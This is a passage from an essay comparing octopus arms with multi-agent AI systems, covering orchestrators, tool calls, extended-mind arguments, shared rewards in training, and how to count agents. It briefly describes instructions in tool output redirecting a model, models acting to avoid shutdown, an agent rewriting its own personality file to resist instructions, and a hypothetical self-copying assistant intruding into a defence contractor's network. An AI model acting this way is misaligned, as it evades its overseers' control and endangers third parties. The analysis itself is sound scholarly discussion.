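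The word "rivals" overstates the conflict in the system. A critic and a writer have different instructions, but both are there to produce a correct analysis. Some of the coherence also comes from the user. The system passes the problem to the user when critics make incompatible demands, and the user has to approve every plan before work starts.

The chemical in an octopus's skin works something like a critic's veto, but it acts on contact, before a grip forms, while a critic examines work that already exists. It is also less absolute, because the brain can apparently override it. Nobody has shown that octopus arms have opposing roles. The closest evidence is Godfrey-Smith's observation of arms that seem to pull in different directions, which a single set of aims could also explain.

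### Subagents on the four tests

An orchestrator can resolve conflicts between subagents when the conflicts appear in their summaries. For example, it can compare two different figures for the same company and request another search. It can't resolve the conflict between Alder's year and Cedar's, because the summaries don't show it. Critics can catch more of these conflicts if they have access to the conflicting assumptions.

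Information from one subagent can change what others do, but usually only after a delay. In Anthropic's system, the orchestrator reads a complete set of findings and can then start new subagents with different tasks. Subagents running at the same time can't help each other. If one discovers that a company has changed its name, the others may keep searching for the old name. In April 2026, Yan still listed as an open problem how a subagent could report a discovery that should change the others' work. An octopus has less trouble here, since it can use what one arm has learned to guide another.

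Anthropic's 2025 design failed most clearly at redirection. The orchestrator couldn't steer its subagents once they had started, and one slow search could hold up the whole system. The arm in the texture maze, by contrast, switched to the other tube mid-search. Newer designs do better. Cognition's manager, for example, can coordinate child agents while they work, though Yan doesn't report how quickly or reliably a child changes course.

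Subagents generally work toward common ends because each one gets its task from the same orchestrator and has no career or customers of its own to protect. But a subagent can only pursue the task as its briefing describes it, which is why the one that studied the 2021 car-chip shortage worked diligently on something nobody wanted.

Orchestrated systems therefore pass the common-ends test fairly well but only partly pass the others. They do best when the subtasks are independent, which is also when they need coherence least.

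### One agent or good coordination among several?

Good performance doesn't show that a system has become one agent. In Kim and colleagues' results for financial analysis, groups with an orchestrator completed 63.1 per cent of the tasks, and groups of equals that debated until they agreed completed 60.9 per cent. If the higher score were evidence that the orchestrated group was one agent, the lower score would be nearly as good a reason to call a group of separate debaters one agent.

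The orchestrated arrangement that nearly doubled the score in financial analysis halved it in Minecraft. The system had the same kinds of parts and connections for both tasks, but they suited financial analysis better. It would be odd to treat that difference in fit as a difference in whether the system was one agent.

A better test would be to change the user's request halfway through a task and record how many of the running subagents change course. A researcher could also plant a finding in one subagent's search results that makes a second subagent's work pointless, and see whether the second one stops. A system whose subagents all adjusted would have some of the integration that the maze experiments found in the octopus. Anthropic's 2025 design would fail both tests, however good its final reports were.

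An orchestrated system is still arguably more unified than a kitchen full of cooks. A cook has a life outside the restaurant, whereas a subagent typically exists only for its task and has no aims beyond its briefing. But the absence of competing aims doesn't make a system integrated. The subagents that researched Alder and Cedar had no competing aims, and they still produced an answer whose parts didn't fit together.

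Most of the unity in these systems is in the orchestrator, whose context holds the user's request, the plan and the collected findings. The orchestrator can replace a subagent that fails and carry on, but if the orchestrator itself fails, its subagents may complete their searches and nothing will use the results. For now, "one agent with temporary helpers" describes such a system better than "one agent made of many". Yan seems to agree that these systems are not yet as coherent as a single agent, since he lists making a managed team feel that coherent among Cognition's goals for the rest of 2026.

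## Is a delegated tool call like moving an arm?

A language model by itself can only produce text, so an AI agent has to make a tool call to search the web, run a program or book a ticket. Its tools are like limbs in that the agent acts through them, but they vary far more than octopus arms do, and many belong to someone other than the agent's developer or user.

### What happens during a tool call

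Suppose a traveller asks an assistant for the last train from Leeds to York tonight.

1. The assistant's developer has already put a description of each tool into the model's context. One of the tools is a timetable search, which needs two stations and a time.
2. The model reads the question and writes a request in a fixed format. It names the timetable search and fills in "Leeds", "York" and "after 9 p.m.". It produces the request token by token, like any other text.
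3. The software around the model, called the *harness*, recognises the request and checks whether the model may use that tool. It may also ask the user for permission.
4. The harness runs the search. The model normally does nothing in the meantime.
5. The harness adds the result to the model's context as text, for example "22:48, 23:15".
6. The model runs again with the longer context. It either answers the traveller or makes another call.

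The 2026 revision of Boer and Sileno's *Anchoring Distributed Agency* describes the harness as the software that executes tool calls, manages memory, handles errors and enforces security boundaries. The model never accesses the timetable directly, and if the harness blocks the request, nothing happens. An octopus's brain also acts through an intermediary, the nerve cells in the arm, but those cells don't check whether the brain has permission to reach.

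| | An octopus reaches for a crab | A model looks up a train |
|---|---|---|
| What selects the action? | The brain, from what the eyes see | The model, from the text in its context |
| What fills in the detail? | Circuits in the arm | Code that the tool's programmers wrote |
| What comes back? | Signals from the arm as it moves and touches things | Usually one block of text at the end |
| Can the action change midway? | Yes in a slow search by touch, less clearly in a fast reach | Usually not, though the harness may be able to cancel it |

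A delegated tool call and an octopus arm movement are quite similar in how they separate selection from detail. The brain only has to select, aim and scale a motor programme, and the model only has to name a tool and supply a few arguments. Neither needs information about how the arm or the tool does the work.

A tool call is less like an arm movement in how it handles feedback and correction. An octopus's arm could switch tubes partway through the texture maze, but a timetable search that starts with the wrong date will finish with the wrong date. An agent can partly get around this by making shorter calls. If it reads a 300-page document one page at a time, it can stop after page three, but it can still correct course only between calls.

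### From calculator to subagent

A calculator can make up for a model's weakness at arithmetic. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, repeat an early example in which GPT-3 correctly solved *x* + 4 = 10 but gave 50000 as the solution to *x* + 40000 = 100000. They couldn't reproduce the error with a newer model. A calculator would have got both right. But it receives only the numbers and does nothing between calls, so it is an instrument, like a hammer, and has little in common with an arm.

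A search engine is a little closer to an octopus's arm, because it has information the model lacks and its program selects which pages to show. But an ordinary search engine can't detect that its results are irrelevant and try again with different words, so the model has to do that. An octopus's arm can keep sweeping around inside a crevice until it touches something.

The arm comparison begins to fit when a program keeps running and responds to its surroundings. Suppose a model sets a greenhouse program to hold the temperature at 20 degrees overnight. The program reads the thermometers and opens or closes the vents, while the model can check on it every hour and change the target or stop it. The program is semi-autonomous in the same sense as an arm. A simulation that works through a fixed calculation has no more autonomy than a calculator, even if it runs all night, because it doesn't respond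 to its surroundings.

A tool can also have another model behind it. The first model might write "find out why customers are cancelling", and the second then plans the work, chooses its own tools and reports back. The second model is effectively a subagent, and some orchestrators do start their subagents through tool calls. The calling model sends a request and gets text back whether the tool is a subagent or an instrument such as a calculator. One practical way to tell them apart is by what happens when the first attempt fails, because a calculator returns an error while a subagent can try something else.

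### Agents assembled from separate parts

A tool doesn't have to be semi-autonomous to be part of an agent. An octopus's beak is part of the octopus even though it isn't semi-autonomous.

*Decomposing Agency* (Cotton-Barratt and Douglas, 2024) argues that an agent needs four things, which can come from different systems. In its example, a person making tea has a goal (a cup of tea), the capacity to act (hands and legs), awareness of her situation (where the kettle is) and the ability to plan (go downstairs and put the kettle on). One person normally has all four, but when a doctor treats a patient in a coma, the doctor supplies the planning, awareness and action, and the goal comes from the patient's wishes.

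An AI agent can be divided in the same way. The traveller supplies the goal, the model plans, the timetable supplies information, and a booking tool supplies the power to act. The harness, which Cotton-Barratt and Douglas call scaffolding, connects these components. On this account, components can make up an agent even if none of them is an agent on its own.

It is harder to say where such an agent ends. If the assistant orders a pizza for the traveller, the pizzeria supplies the ability to make it, but few people would call the cook part of the assistant. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas similarly ask whether to treat the systems an agent pays for as part of a larger agent. One of them later commented that the essay is "asking a lot more questions than it's answering".

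A reader of the essay also doubted that the components would combine so freely. What an agent needs to notice depends on what it wants and what it can do, so components adapted to one another should work better than components combined arbitrarily. An octopus's brain and arms have worked together all its life, whereas a model may know nothing about a tool except its description.

### Otto's notebook

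*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) gives the best-known argument for counting tools as part of a mind. In its example, Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook. He looks up the museum's address in it and walks there too.

1. If something outside the head does a job that we would call thinking if it happened inside the head, it is part of the person's thinking. Philosophers call this the parity principle.
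2. Otto's notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.
3. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address.
4. Otto therefore believed it before he opened the notebook, and the notebook is part of his mind.

Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind only because he always has it with him, rarely acts without consulting it, can easily get at the information, and automatically believes what he reads there. They also suggest, more tentatively, that he must have consciously accepted the information at some point.

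In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa argue against Clark that using something reliably, however closely, doesn't make it part of one's thinking. They open with a joke: "Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4?" Clark, they say, would answer that it was coupled to the mathematician. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, says that Adams and Aizawa accept that thinking could in principle extend beyond the brain, but deny that it does.

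The joke is a little unfair, because a part of a thinker doesn't have to think. A single neuron doesn't believe that 2 + 2 = 4 either. But Adams and Aizawa are right that using something reliably isn't enough to make it part of the user. A den doesn't become part of an octopus just because the octopus returns to it every day.

### Does a language model have a notebook?

Recent work on AI agents puts the idea of the extended mind to practical use. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agent design as moving work out of the model and into memory, reusable skills and other external structures, and says that many of the largest gains in reliability come without changing the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a system may have an ability its bare model lacks. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, for example, adding explicit steps for reasoning and verification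 turned failed coordination into reasonable play. But a pencil also improves a mathematician's results, so these gains alone don't show that the additions are part of the agent rather than tools it uses.

Smart and colleagues, including Clark, who co-wrote the original argument, examined Digital Andy, a system they had built by combining a GPT model with a database of passages from 58 of Clark's publications. When a user asks a question, an app finds the passages closest to it in meaning and adds them to the model's prompt. Asked "Who is Otto?", the model with its default settings gave the Germanic origins of the name, while Digital Andy correctly described the man with the notebook.

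The database looks like Otto's notebook, but there are two difficulties. The first is that the database may be redundant. The model also identified Otto without it once the researchers told it to impersonate Clark, so it must already have learned something about him in training. The researchers conclude that this overlap doesn't matter as long as the model uses the retrieved passages, since Inga could carry a notebook too.

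The other difficulty is that Otto looks things up in his notebook himself, while in Digital Andy the app does this for the model. The app also receives the question and delivers the answer, so the model could just as well be an extension of the app. Smart and colleagues therefore conclude that Digital Andy isn't an extended system, though they note that this is the lead author's view and that they don't all agree on how much the problem matters. They expect the problem to disappear in models that choose for themselves when to look something up, which tool calls allow. A harness still carries out the request, but a go-between can't be enough to stop a tool from being part of the system, since an octopus's arm is part of its body even though nerve cells relay signals between the brain and the arm's muscles.

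Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, turn two of the notebook conditions, constant presence and easy access, into a speed test. They calculate how many times an agent can afford to consult its memory in one step of reasoning:

*f* = (*β* / (1 − *β*)) × (*r* / *c*)

Here *f* is the number of lookups, *r* is the time the reasoning takes, *c* is the time for one lookup, and *β* is the largest share of the total time that memory may use. Suppose *r* is one second and *β* is a tenth. If everything runs on the agent's own machine, a lookup takes about 0.00012 seconds and the agent can make about 950 of them. If lookups depend on remote services, each takes about 0.31 seconds and *f* falls to 0.36, so the agent can't make even one per step within the limit. Khan and Lipizzi say that the local store can count as the agent's working memory, while the remote one is a tool the agent consults.

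In one of their experiments, a model had a fixed time allowance for checking whether it had already taken an action. It took none of 12 possible redundant actions with a local store, and an average of 7.2 with a delay of 110 milliseconds. But at that delay, even a single lookup took longer than the allowance. The experiment therefore shows that losing access to memory hurts performance, but not that fast memory is part of the agent.

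Speed is also a poor guide to what is part of an octopus. A nerve signal can take about 200 milliseconds to travel along an arm and back, longer than the 110 milliseconds that Khan and Lipizzi give for a round trip to a remote database. They limit their claim to working memory and accept that a slow memory store could work for a thinker that is slow enough.

They also found that fast access wasn't enough. In another task, agents saved up to 17 items in a local store but read from it only once per run. *The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026) makes a similar point about indexed files. With 100 entries per index page, an agent can find one note among a million in three steps, while reading through them all could take thousands. Mainen argues that a model with such files is "a different cognitive system" rather than just a model with a tool, but only if it consults them. In his experiments, models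 sometimes bypassed the index because they seemed to know the answer already.

Automatic belief is the hardest of Otto's conditions to apply. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that people shouldn't automatically believe a language model's output, so a person who uses a model well is consulting it, not extending their mind with it. Similarly, the more carefully a model checks the web pages it reads, the less they resemble Otto's notebook. But if it accepts them without checking, anyone who can write a web page can influence what it does.

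### Tools that serve someone else

Tools can pass most of the tests of coherence with the model's help. A model can choose between conflicting results from two tools, use one tool's output in its next call to another, and change course between calls. The test of common ends is harder to pass because a tool, unlike an octopus's arm, may belong to someone else and serve that owner's interests. A search company, for example, can rank pages to suit its advertisers, change its service without notice or cut the agent off.

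A tool's output may also contain someone else's instructions. In Digital Andy's prompt, the developers' instructions, the retrieved passages and the user's question appear one after another under separate headings. The headings label the parts, but they are only more text. The developers told the model not to mention the retrieved passages, and it occasionally did so anyway. A model that sometimes fails to follow its developers' instructions may also follow instructions it shouldn't, including a sentence in a web page that reads like an order.

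An octopus's senses can mislead it too. A well-camouflaged crab can make it think there is nothing to eat, but the crab can't use the octopus's suckers to give it a new goal. Text from a tool can give a language model false information, and it can also change the model's goal.

Developers can train models to treat tool output as information, not orders. They can also restrict what each tool may do and require the user's approval for serious actions. The training can fail, and the other measures limit the damage but don't stop tool output from influencing the model.

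The greenhouse program avoids most of this trouble if it runs on the grower's computer and returns only temperatures and vent positions. A faulty thermometer could still mislead the model, but a list of numbers is unlikely to contain an instruction. A second model rented from another company can do much more, and its autonomy makes it more like an octopus's arm. But it answers in free text and may have read pages written by strangers, so the model that called it has more reason to check its answers.

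## What binds an octopus together that AI components lack?

An octopus's arms all serve the same animal. They grew from the same fertilised egg as its brain, evolved along with the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and die soon after the animal does. An AI system assembled from a rented model, a search company's tool and a few subagents has no such shared history. How much this matters depends on what each of these facts contributes to the octopus's coherence, and on whether engineers can get the same effect another way.

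### What makes a group of parts an organism

Every animal descends from single cells that once lived and reproduced on their own, so biologists have had to explain how groups of competing units became single organisms. In *Beyond society*, Queller and Strassmann (2009) propose that an organism is a group whose parts cooperate almost unanimously, with hardly any conflict. They drop most of the traditional requirements, so the parts needn't touch, have the same genes, develop from a single cell or even belong to the same species.

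*The social organism* calls an organism "fraternal" if it is made of similar units, such as an octopus's cells, and "egalitarian" if it is made of different units, such as a fungus and an alga. Slides by Queller give examples of different species living together. A lichen is a fungus living with algae or bacteria, and aphids depend on bacteria called *Buchnera* that live inside their cells. By analogy, an orchestrator whose subagents run on the same weights as it does would be fraternal, and a model working with other companies' tools would be egalitarian.

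*The social organism* adds that an organism can't belong to a larger group that is just as unified. An arm's cells cooperate very closely, but the arm isn't an organism because the octopus it belongs to is just as unified. By contrast, the subagents that researched Alder and Cedar each ran a search that made sense by itself, but their combined answer was wrong, so each subagent was more unified than the whole system.

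In his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith asks more narrowly how clearly a group reproduces as a single thing. He looks for three features: a bottleneck, or narrow stage between generations, such as an egg; a germ line, where only some of the parts reproduce; and integration, or how much the parts depend on one another. An octopus ranks high on all three, and a herd of buffalo ranks very low.

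AI models get an odd mix of scores. Every copy of a model comes from one file of weights, which is as narrow a bottleneck as an egg. Running a model doesn't normally change its weights, so instances are like body cells, and the developer holds the equivalent of the germ line. But a team of subagents doesn't produce offspring teams and is usually much less integrated than an octopus.

### A shared genome

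Apart from rare mutations, every cell in an octopus's arms has the same genes as its eggs or sperm. W. D. Hamilton's rule of 1964 shows why this favours cooperation. A gene for helping others spreads when

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up and *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient has. Their relatedness, *r*, is 0 for unrelated animals, 1/2 for full siblings and 1 for clones.

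Suppose an octopus's lost arms could grow into new animals, as the arms of some starfish can, and an eel attacks it. An arm that breaks off and drifts away will leave two offspring on average. If the arm stays and keeps the eel busy, the eel eats it, but the rest of the octopus escapes and leaves three more offspring than it otherwise would.

- If *r* is 1, *rb* is 3, which is more than 2, so selection favours the sacrifice.
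- If *r* is 1/2, *rb* is only 1.5, so selection favours leaving. The sacrifice would have to produce more than four extra offspring to be worthwhile.

A real octopus arm can't reproduce by itself, so *c* is 0 and selection favours the sacrifice whenever it helps the animal at all, whether *r* is 1 or 1/2. The shared genome removes a different kind of conflict. If an arm were only half related to the rest of the body, its genes could spread faster if its cells replaced the eggs. In a real octopus, this would not spread the arm's genes any faster, because the eggs already carry the same genes.

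The members of an insect colony are relatives but not clones. Strassmann and Queller (2007) explain in *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms* that relatedness accounts for most of a colony's cooperation but also predicts some conflict. Workers and queens disagree over how many males and females to raise. Some workers try to produce their own sons, and other workers often stop them.

Starting each generation from one cell keeps an organism's cells closely related. When growers propagate plants vegetatively for many generations, mutations build up in different layers of cells, and a single plant comes to contain genetically different parts (Oxford University Press, 2018). Sexual reproduction passes the lineage through a single cell again, which restores high relatedness.

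The best argument that AI components have a similar bond is that copies of a model share something very like a genome. *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) compares a model's weights to DNA, and its instructions and surroundings to the conditions that affect how DNA is expressed. An agent and the subagent it starts may have the same weights but different contexts, memories and permissions. Jeong likens this to one genome producing different types of cell.

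The comparison works for inheritance and expression but not for reproduction. A subagent doesn't produce more copies of its weights by doing its job well, because people decide how many copies to run. Customer demand could still act as a kind of selection, since customers abandon bad models and pay for good ones, which leads companies to make more copies of helpful weights. This could even favour cooperation between copies, because they all have the weights that benefit. But this selection has had only a few years to act on a small number of models, and developers shape each model's behaviour mostly through training.

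Jeong's own experiments suggest that agents with identical weights can still behave very differently. In a simulated economy, agents had to trade and negotiate to survive. Those running on Mistral 7B, a small model, survived 95 per cent of the time when instructed to act as citizens, but 15 per cent of the time when instructed to act as merchants. Agents running on Claude Haiku were much less sensitive to their role. These figures measure survival, not cooperation, so they don't show whether copies in different roles would work against one another.

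Copies can come to differ through their own edits as well as through their instructions. Jeong also describes an agent that was allowed to edit the file defining its personality. Over 30 days the file changed 14 times, and the agent made 12 of those changes. It deleted the phrase "eager to please" and gave itself the right to push back against instructions. This is a single anecdote, but two copies that edited their files this way could become quite different without any change to their weights.

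Cancer shows that even a shared genome doesn't guarantee cooperation. Tumour cells descend from the same egg as the rest of the body, yet they multiply at its expense. Mutations usually make their genome slightly different from that of the body's other cells, but they are still far more closely related to those cells than siblings are to each other. Strassmann finds it surprising, from an evolutionary point of view, that cancer isn't more common (Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin, 2019).

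*Cooperation and Conflict in the Evolution of Multicellularity* argues that common descent isn't enough to make cells into an organism; they also need adaptations that regulate conflict. The chemical that stops an octopus's suckers from gripping its own skin is a simple example, since it prevents conflicts between arms that already have the same genes.

AI components lack a shared genome, but this is a weak reason to expect them to be incoherent. The partners in a lichen cooperate although they belong to different species, and Anthropic's research system worked well with different models as its orchestrator and subagents. Shared weights give copies of a model the same abilities and many of the same habits, but they don't create a common interest or replace the rules and checks that settle conflicts.

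### A shared fate

An octopus's arms depend on one mouth and one blood supply, so an arm can't do well while the animal starves. A subagent or another company's search tool loses nothing when the AI system as a whole fails. The subagent ends with its task whether the task went well or badly, and the search tool carries on serving its other customers.

A shared fate can produce cooperation without shared genes, as it does between aphids and their *Buchnera* bacteria. The bacteria pass from mother aphid to offspring and can't live anywhere else, so a strain that harms its aphid also harms itself. But cooperation doesn't always need such a permanent bond. In another of Queller's examples, a squid collects glowing bacteria from the seawater and expels most of them every morning, and those bacteria can live without the squid.

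A rented tool is more like the squid's bacteria than like an octopus arm. The agent may use it once and never again. The agent and the tool can still work together as long as both sides benefit, which for the tool's owner normally means getting paid.

Developers can give subagents a common reward in training. Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights so that behavior that led to a high reward becomes more likely. If every agent's reward depends only on the team's result, no agent can score well by undermining the team.

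A common reward may be able to replace a shared fate, even though the reward stops when training ends and an octopus is in danger all its life. The reward shapes how a model behaves after training, much as shared fate shaped how arms behave now through its effects on past animals. An arm grips a rock today because, over many generations, octopuses whose arms let go too easily left fewer offspring, not because it would die otherwise.

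When many parts share one final reward, it is hard to tell what each contributed, and Zhang (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* that this gets harder as the task gets longer. Suppose ten subagents work on a report about semiconductors, and the report is good even though one of them researched the wrong shortage. If all ten get the same reward, training reinforces that mistake along with the good work.

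Evolution has the same problem, since an octopus with one poor reflex may still breed successfully. Selection works anyway because it acts on huge numbers of animals over many generations. Engineers can't run tests on that scale, so they try to estimate what would have happened without a particular agent. Zhang points out that ordinary training runs don't contain this information. If an orchestrator starts a subagent, there is no record of how the same run would have gone without that subagent.

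A common reward can therefore have much of the effect of a shared fate, but only for components trained on the whole system's results. A search company doesn't train its tool to make one customer's agent succeed, so the agent's developer has to rely on contracts, payment and limited permissions, as people do when they hire one another.

### Parts that evolved together

The chemical in an octopus's skin would be useless if its suckers didn't respond to it. Likewise, a simple command from the brain can produce a reach only because the arm has circuits that fill in the details. Natural selection fitted these parts to each other. In AI systems, a model and a tool may be unrelated until a developer connects them.

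However, developers can train components to work together. Zhang considers Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the clearest public example of a model trained to coordinate other agents. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can also run several agents in parallel, but the companies haven't disclosed whether they train models for this coordination.

The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes the training of what Moonshot calls an agent swarm.

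1. The developers save fixed copies of the model from partway through its training. These copies act as the subagents, and their weights are *frozen*, which means that they don't change any further.
2. The orchestrator gets a task that is hard to finish one step at a time within the limits, such as searching many independent sources. Its instructions don't tell it to divide the work.
3. The orchestrator decides whether to start subagents and what to ask them. It treats their answers as information from outside, much like search results.
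4. The result earns a reward, and training adjusts only the orchestrator.

The developers froze the subagents because of the credit problem. Whether the final answer is right or wrong, it doesn't show how well each subagent did. Freezing them also made training more stable. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares the arrangement to a football team in which only the coach is learning, because the team would fall into chaos if every player changed tactics at once.

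The reward has three terms:

*r* = *λ*₁*r*₁ + *λ*₂*r*₂ + *r*₃

The term *r*₃ measures how good the result is. The other two terms discourage bad shortcuts that orchestrators tend to find. An orchestrator may learn to do everything alone, so *r*₁ rewards it for starting subagents. It could then raise its score by starting many subagents with pointless jobs, so *r*₂ rewards it for subtasks that get finished. The developers gradually reduce *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ to zero during training, so by the end only *r*₃ affects the reward.

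They also limit the orchestrator's time in a way that rewards sensible divisions of work. At each stage they count the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + slowest subagent's steps)

Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to start three subagents, which take 4, 6 and 10 steps, and then one more step to combine their answers. The team takes 22 steps, but only 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 of them are critical. Splitting the longest job into two jobs of five steps each reduces the critical count to 1 + 6 + 1 = 8. Adding a subagent with a pointless three-step job doesn't reduce the critical count.

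Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, reports that in wide searches the swarm needed between a little over a fifth and a third as many critical steps as a single agent to reach the same performance. That comparison measures the benefit of working in parallel, not of training the orchestrator. The technical report has better evidence about training, because it shows that accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose as training went on. Sha and colleagues' results with their branching system fit this.

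Kimi's training still differs from the octopus's evolution, which could change both the brain and the arms. Only Kimi's orchestrator was trained. It learned to use its subagents, but they didn't learn to be useful to it. They had no chance to learn, for example, to mention which months a growth figure covers. Moonshot still trained only the orchestrator for an April 2026 version that can run up to 300 subagents, compared with 100 before. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, a help page that covers the newer K3 Swarm model, names the same training method.

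Other researchers have tried to train both sides. Zhang's survey includes M-GRPO, which trains a main agent and its subagents, and MATPO, which trains a single model to play two roles. It also cites *Dr. MAS*, which supports Moonshot's caution. In that study, training became unstable when researchers applied a common reinforcement-learning method to several agents without adapting it.

Researchers have also neglected redirection in joint training, and it is where orchestrated systems do worst. Zhang found that none of the 84 works he collected uses reinforcement learning to teach a system when to stop, and none trains a system to be easier for people to steer in the middle of a task. Anthropic has warned that subagents make such steering harder.

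Changes after training are another risk. Zhang notes that developers have to treat the harness as fixed while they train. If they later rewrite it, or a supplier changes one of the tools, the orchestrator may have learned to work with a harness or tool that no longer exists. An octopus's arms don't suddenly change design, and a regrown arm develops from the same genes as the one it replaces.

Evolved integration probably contributes more to the octopus's coherence than shared genome or shared fate, because it includes the mechanisms that coordinate the arms' actions. Of the three, it is also the one engineers can imitate most directly. Their results so far are promising but incomplete, since only the orchestrator was trained in the best-documented commercial system.

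### Living tissue and consciousness

Some philosophers and scientists think AI systems lack something more basic, which is life. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He argues against computational functionalism, the view that the right kind of computation is enough to produce consciousness.

Seth thinks that conscious AI is unlikely on the current path, but that it becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. One of his reasons is that brains may do things that a digital computer can only approximate. Exact timing may matter in a brain, and so may continuous electromagnetic fields, whereas only the order of the steps matters in a digital computation.

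In *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, Godfrey-Smith argues that consciousness arises from rhythmic electrical activity across the membranes of living brain cells, and that artificial hardware probably can't reproduce this activity. On his view, different things go on inside a brain and a computer, whatever program the computer runs. He isn't claiming that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, and still differ in whether they are conscious.

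Even if Seth and Godfrey-Smith are both right, their arguments don't count against coherence in AI. Seth distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, which he defines by what a system can do. Godfrey-Smith thinks the make-up of a nervous system matters less to intelligence and cognition than to felt experience. Programs can already exchange information, settle conflicts and stop one another without cell membranes.

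These arguments also don't settle how many minds an octopus has. Seth holds that only living things can be conscious. The arms meet that requirement, since their nerve cells are as alive as those in the brain. But he allows that some living things may not be conscious.

An octopus's blood supply helps make it coherent by tying the survival of the arms to that of the whole animal. A reward shared by AI components can partly replace that tie. If Seth is right, the blood supply may also matter to consciousness for a different reason, because it keeps the cells alive, and a shared reward would not replace that function.

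### What AI components can share that arms can't

AI systems also have some advantages over an octopus. A developer can start a hundred subagents, each with all the abilities of the original model. An octopus can't grow extra arms for a difficult job, and an arm it loses takes weeks or months to grow back.

AI agents can also pass on memory more easily. An octopus can use what it learned with one arm to guide another, but it can't give that knowledge to a different octopus, whereas an AI agent's notes can be copied word for word to any number of other agents. Jeong points out that a subagent's context disappears when the subagent ends, while memory files can survive, so the system has to save anything useful before the subagent ends. If the system had kept the full record of the search on Cedar, the orchestrator could have checked it and found that the financial year ended in March. A system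 can also copy the orchestrator's entire context into each new subagent, but the subagents can still make conflicting choices afterwards, as Yan's example showed.

Copying could also help with the credit problem. Engineers can save a system when the orchestrator is deciding whether to start a subagent, then continue the task both with and without the subagent. This would provide the comparison that ordinary training runs lack. Evolution lacked it too, because an octopus's life can't be replayed with one reflex changed. Each outcome depends partly on chance, so engineers would have to repeat both versions many times, which would take a lot of compute.

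Exact copies of a model share its faults. If a model tends to misread dates written in a certain format, a hundred copies of it will probably misread the same date. An orchestrator could easily treat their agreement as strong evidence that the reading is correct. Isotopes AI mixes models from different companies for this reason.

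## Do copies of one model behave as a single agent?

Copies of a model can make the same mistakes without being a single agent. A hundred copies may all misread the same date and still have different goals, just as identical twins can share a bad habit and want different things. This matters in practice when a model starts copies of itself. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself, and some AI in the resulting group gets into a defence contractor's network.

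### Counting agents by what they want

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity a court might need to establish. "Thin" identity ties an AI's action to the person or company behind it. "Thick" identity picks out the AI agent that acted, which matters when no human could reasonably have prevented the harm. If a shop assistant attacks a customer, the shop may have to pay, but the law also punishes the assistant, who could have prevented the attack most easily.

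One way to identify an agent is to look for "coherent bundles of beliefs and desires". Beliefs and desires belong to one agent if they work together to produce its actions. This test depends only on behaviour, so an agent needn't be conscious.

They illustrate the idea with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whichever twin does wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes to keep Betty free. The law can then deter them only by punishing both, so it has to treat them as one agent with two bodies.

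The two stories have the same number of bodies and differ only in what the twins want. Likewise, the number of AI agents needn't match the number of models or instances. Copies of the household assistant resemble the second pair of twins if every copy would accept being shut down as long as the internet connection improved, and the first pair if each copy wants to finish its own job even when that ruins another's. A model from another company could belong to the same agent as the copies if it shared their goals.

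Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because some models act to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues point out that this will reduce a model's incentive to avoid shutdown only if its goals are tied to its weights. Preserving the weights doesn't help an instance whose goal is to finish one particular conversation. The goal may also be for that instance to finish the conversation itself, rather than have another instance do it, just as a climber who wants to reach the top of Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend gets there.

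The criterion is easy to apply to Anna and Betty because the story states what they want. Nobody can yet read an AI's goals from its weights, and two copies may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

### Corporations run by AI

The "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, is meant to avoid this difficulty by giving AIs a reason to sort themselves into coherent groups.

1. A person sets up the corporation and is publicly recorded as its owner. The corporation can hold property, make contracts and be sued.
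2. The owner gives an AI manager a secure digital certificate. An action counts as the corporation's only if it carries this certificate.
3. The manager can give other AIs limited permissions. It needs the corporation's money and computing power for its own goals, so it has a reason to trust only AIs that share those goals.
4. Corporations that trust the wrong AIs waste their resources and fail. Those that survive should have fairly coherent goals, so the threat of a fine should influence them.

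A court could then hold the corporation liable without deciding whether the assistant and its seventeen copies were one agent or eighteen.

The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, because he expects them to be useful mainly for crime. He also worries that they would move to countries with the weakest rules. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments can enforce registration at points AIs can't easily avoid, such as access to American markets and computing power. This reply assumes that AIs can't get computing power by breaking into someone else's system.

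### Copies that predict one another

Pando, an aspen grove in Utah, has about 47,000 genetically identical trunks growing from a single root system. It can be considered one organism, weighing some 6,600 tons, but its trunks are also separate in the sense that felling one leaves the others standing. A cutting planted miles away would be even harder to classify, because it would share Pando's genes but not its roots.

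Copies of a model resemble the trunks of Pando, an aspen colony with a single root system. The copies have the same weights, much as the trunks have the same genes, and one copy can keep running after another stops. Nothing like Pando's roots connects running copies, but they may be able to coordinate without a connection, because each can use its own reasoning to predict what the others will do.

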